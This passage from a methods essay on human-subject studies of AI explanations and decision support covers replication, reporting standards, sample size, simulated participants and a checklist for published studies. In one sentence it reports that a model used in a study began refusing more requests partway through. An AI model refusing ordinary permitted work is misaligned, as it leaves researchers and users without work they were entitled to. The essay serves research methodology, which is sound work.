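Teams that share a protocol still change parts of the study, and readers need to know which parts. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, propose rating a replication as identical, similar or different to the original on eight points: stimuli, task, procedure, interface, environment, data, participants and analysis. They applied the scheme to 86 replications in data visualisation. In the loan project, every team would mark the stimuli as "similar" and most other points as "identical".

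Replications are rare in the neighbouring field of usable security and privacy. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, found only 24 papers at 13 venues between 2016 and 2025 that replicated user studies. None repeated the original study exactly, and the researchers often struggled to work out what had changed.

A shared protocol also passes its faults on to every study that uses it. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) warns that researchers already tend to reuse questionable protocols. If all twenty teams left out the advice-only group, their pooled data would give a very precise estimate but couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. Someone outside the project should review the protocol before anyone copies it.

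### Who has proposed what

Researchers have already called for most of these standards. Peters and Carman want AI journals to ask researchers to justify their sample size, report relevant background such as technical expertise, and state the limits on who the results apply to. Pičulin and colleagues call on the AI community to raise its methodological standards, value good user studies more, and rely less on tests without people. Valuing good user studies more may matter most, since a researcher has little reason to run a 2,000-person study if a 30-person one gets the same credit.

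Rong and colleagues based their guidelines on the models, designs and measures that were common in the 97 papers they surveyed. Following common practice is a sensible way to find a tested questionnaire, but it is a poor way to choose a sample size because many studies in this field use small samples.

Medicine has the most developed rules. CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, and its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, added 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. SPIRIT-AI does the same for trial plans. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small, early studies of AI decision support in clinics, including how users were trained and how often they agreed with the system. These guidelines mainly govern reporting, so a trial could follow every item and still be too small.

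*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, notes that studies of how AI affects human performance have no standards of their own, and refers researchers to CONSORT and SPIRIT, which come from medicine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines to fill that gap, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

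### What venues require

CHI, where many of these studies appear, has not adopted reporting standards, according to *Does Peer Review Need to Change?* (2026), the abstract of a panel at the conference. Its rules have become somewhat stricter, and CHI 2026 (2025) made grossly insufficient detail about methods a new ground for rejecting a paper without full review. CHI 2027's *Guide to Reviewing Papers* treats a lack of transparency as a reason to doubt a contribution and asks reviewers to reward shared software, code and data, but it doesn't mention power analysis or preregistration. CHI 2027's *Guide to a Successful Submission* tells authors to consider who took part in their study and make their claims accordingly. Reviewers would have trouble enforcing this rule, because it sets no test for when a claim is too broad.

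There is little evidence on compliance. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) cites figures showing that the share of CHI papers with published interview protocols rose from 2% in 2017 to 25% in 2022. No audit appears to have measured whether authors now limit their claims as the guide recommends.

Explicit rules may still encourage replication. Of the 13 venues that Mack and colleagues examined, only SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security, specifies what a replication paper should contain, and it published almost half of the 24 replication papers they found. But SOUPS is also the field's main venue, so it might have attracted most of its replication papers anyway.

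### Cost and scarce experts

A doctoral student may not have $12,200 for one experiment. A sequential design can lower the average cost by letting the researcher analyse the data halfway and stop if the answer is clear. Testing twice at the 5% level would raise the false positive rate to about 8%, so each test has to use a threshold of about 2.9%. In the loan experiment, the researcher would plan for up to 2,220 people instead of 2,000 to keep the same power. If the true gain were 2.9 points, the study would stop halfway 46% of the time and use about 1,700 people on average. This assumes that each half of the sample judges its own half of the loans. Studies that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, because a chance overestimate makes stopping more likely.

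Money helps less when participants are scarce. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI access changes people's performance. The median study they discussed had 110 participants. One researcher recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

A reasonable compromise is to estimate the average effect with volunteers, then give a smaller group of professionals the same items to see whether their results clearly differ. Another is to study changes that employers are making anyway. One interviewee suggested that companies releasing an AI tool in stages could work with academics to vary the rollout experimentally. For example, a bank that can't give every branch the tool at once could choose the first branches by lottery, at almost no extra cost.

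### Models that change

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also described models that changed during a study. In one case, what was nominally the same model began refusing more requests, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. For chat tools, the interviewees proposed that developers guarantee access to a fixed version. In the loan experiment, researchers can avoid the problem more simply by saving the AI's recommendation and explanation for all 480 loans before the first participant arrives.

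The model may still be obsolete when the paper appears. That matters less if the study measures something that could also apply to later models, such as how people respond when a wrong recommendation comes with a convincing reason.

In 2022, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed a more ambitious response, which they call integrative experiments. Researchers list the ways experiments could differ, such as the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the task. They then run many combinations under one protocol and fit a model that predicts the results of combinations they haven't tried. Four levels of accuracy, five types of explanation and five tasks make 100 combinations. With 20 people in each, the project needs 2,000.

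No combination would have enough people to support a conclusion on its own, but each type of explanation would have 400. Researchers could test the model by fitting it without some combinations and checking its predictions for them. A new AI system with a known accuracy would fall within the range already tested. The approach can't predict the effect of a feature that the study didn't vary, and with 400 people per type it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more. It is better suited to finding when explanations have large effects than to measuring a small average effect.

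### Room for exploratory work

Strict rules could discourage researchers from trying things out. Alan Dix, who co-wrote a paper in favour of preregistration, makes a version of this argument in *Not at CHI* (2026). He wants a registered plan to be a starting point, from which researchers may depart if they give strong reasons. He argues that the same caution applies to reporting standards, because some good papers will not fit any template.

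An exploratory study can meet a lighter standard by being open about its limits, such as the smallest effect it could reliably detect, which takes only a minute to calculate. *Bloom* (2025), a study of AI support for changing behaviour, had 54 participants and no advance power analysis. It reported that it could reliably detect a difference between groups only if the difference was at least 0.78 standard deviations.

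*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against following only some of its 33 guidelines, because strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. This is persuasive for a study that claims to have measured an effect. A designer who watches six people use a prototype and then revises the interface makes no such claim, and doesn't need to follow the full set.

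### Simulated participants

Researchers can now rehearse a study with language models in place of participants. Liu and colleagues built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and in total they reviewed 98 details that the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or conflicting. By rehearsing the loan experiment, a researcher might find that the placebo group sees the wrong list, or that the analysis code fails, before paying any participants.

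The evidence for replacing people altogether is much weaker. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, although the model tended to exaggerate their size. Such predictions could help researchers choose which of many messages to test, but the bank could not use them to determine whether explanations add 1 point or 3. Those experiments also mostly measured opinions, whereas a study of oversight measures whether people notice an AI's mistakes. A simulated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking.

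Liu and colleagues themselves say that simulated results cannot replace human evidence for claims about people, and they cite findings that simulated answers vary with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. A researcher can exploit this variation unintentionally. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that another run costs almost nothing, so it is easy to keep changing the prompt or the model until the expected result appears. An effect size from a simulation is therefore a poor basis for choosing the sample size of a human study.

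### A checklist for published studies

A "no" to one of these questions seldom makes a study worthless, but it limits what a reader can conclude.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the paper state a decision and the smallest effect that would matter for it? | A significant effect may be too small to matter |
| Did participants make that decision, rather than predict the AI or rate it? | The result may not carry over to decisions |
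| Did one group see the AI's advice without an explanation? | The advice may have produced the whole gain |
| Does the paper report the AI's accuracy alone? | Nobody can tell whether people improved on the AI |
| Did people without explanations have room to improve? | A null result was likely whatever the explanation |
| Was the AI wrong on many different items, at a rate close to that in use? | Claims about over-reliance depend on a few cases or an unusual error rate |
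| With n people per group, is 2.8 × √(2/n) below the effect that would matter, in standard deviations? | A null result is probably inconclusive, and a significant estimate is probably too large |
| Does the analysis allow for differences between people and between items? | The p-values may be too small |
| Did the researchers register the main comparison in advance? | Treat the finding as exploratory |
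| For a claim of "no effect", does the 90% interval fit within limits set in advance? | The study has not shown that the effect is negligible |
| Do the people and tasks match those in the conclusion? | Apply the result only to people and tasks like those in the study |
| Are the answer-level data available? | Other researchers cannot check the analysis |
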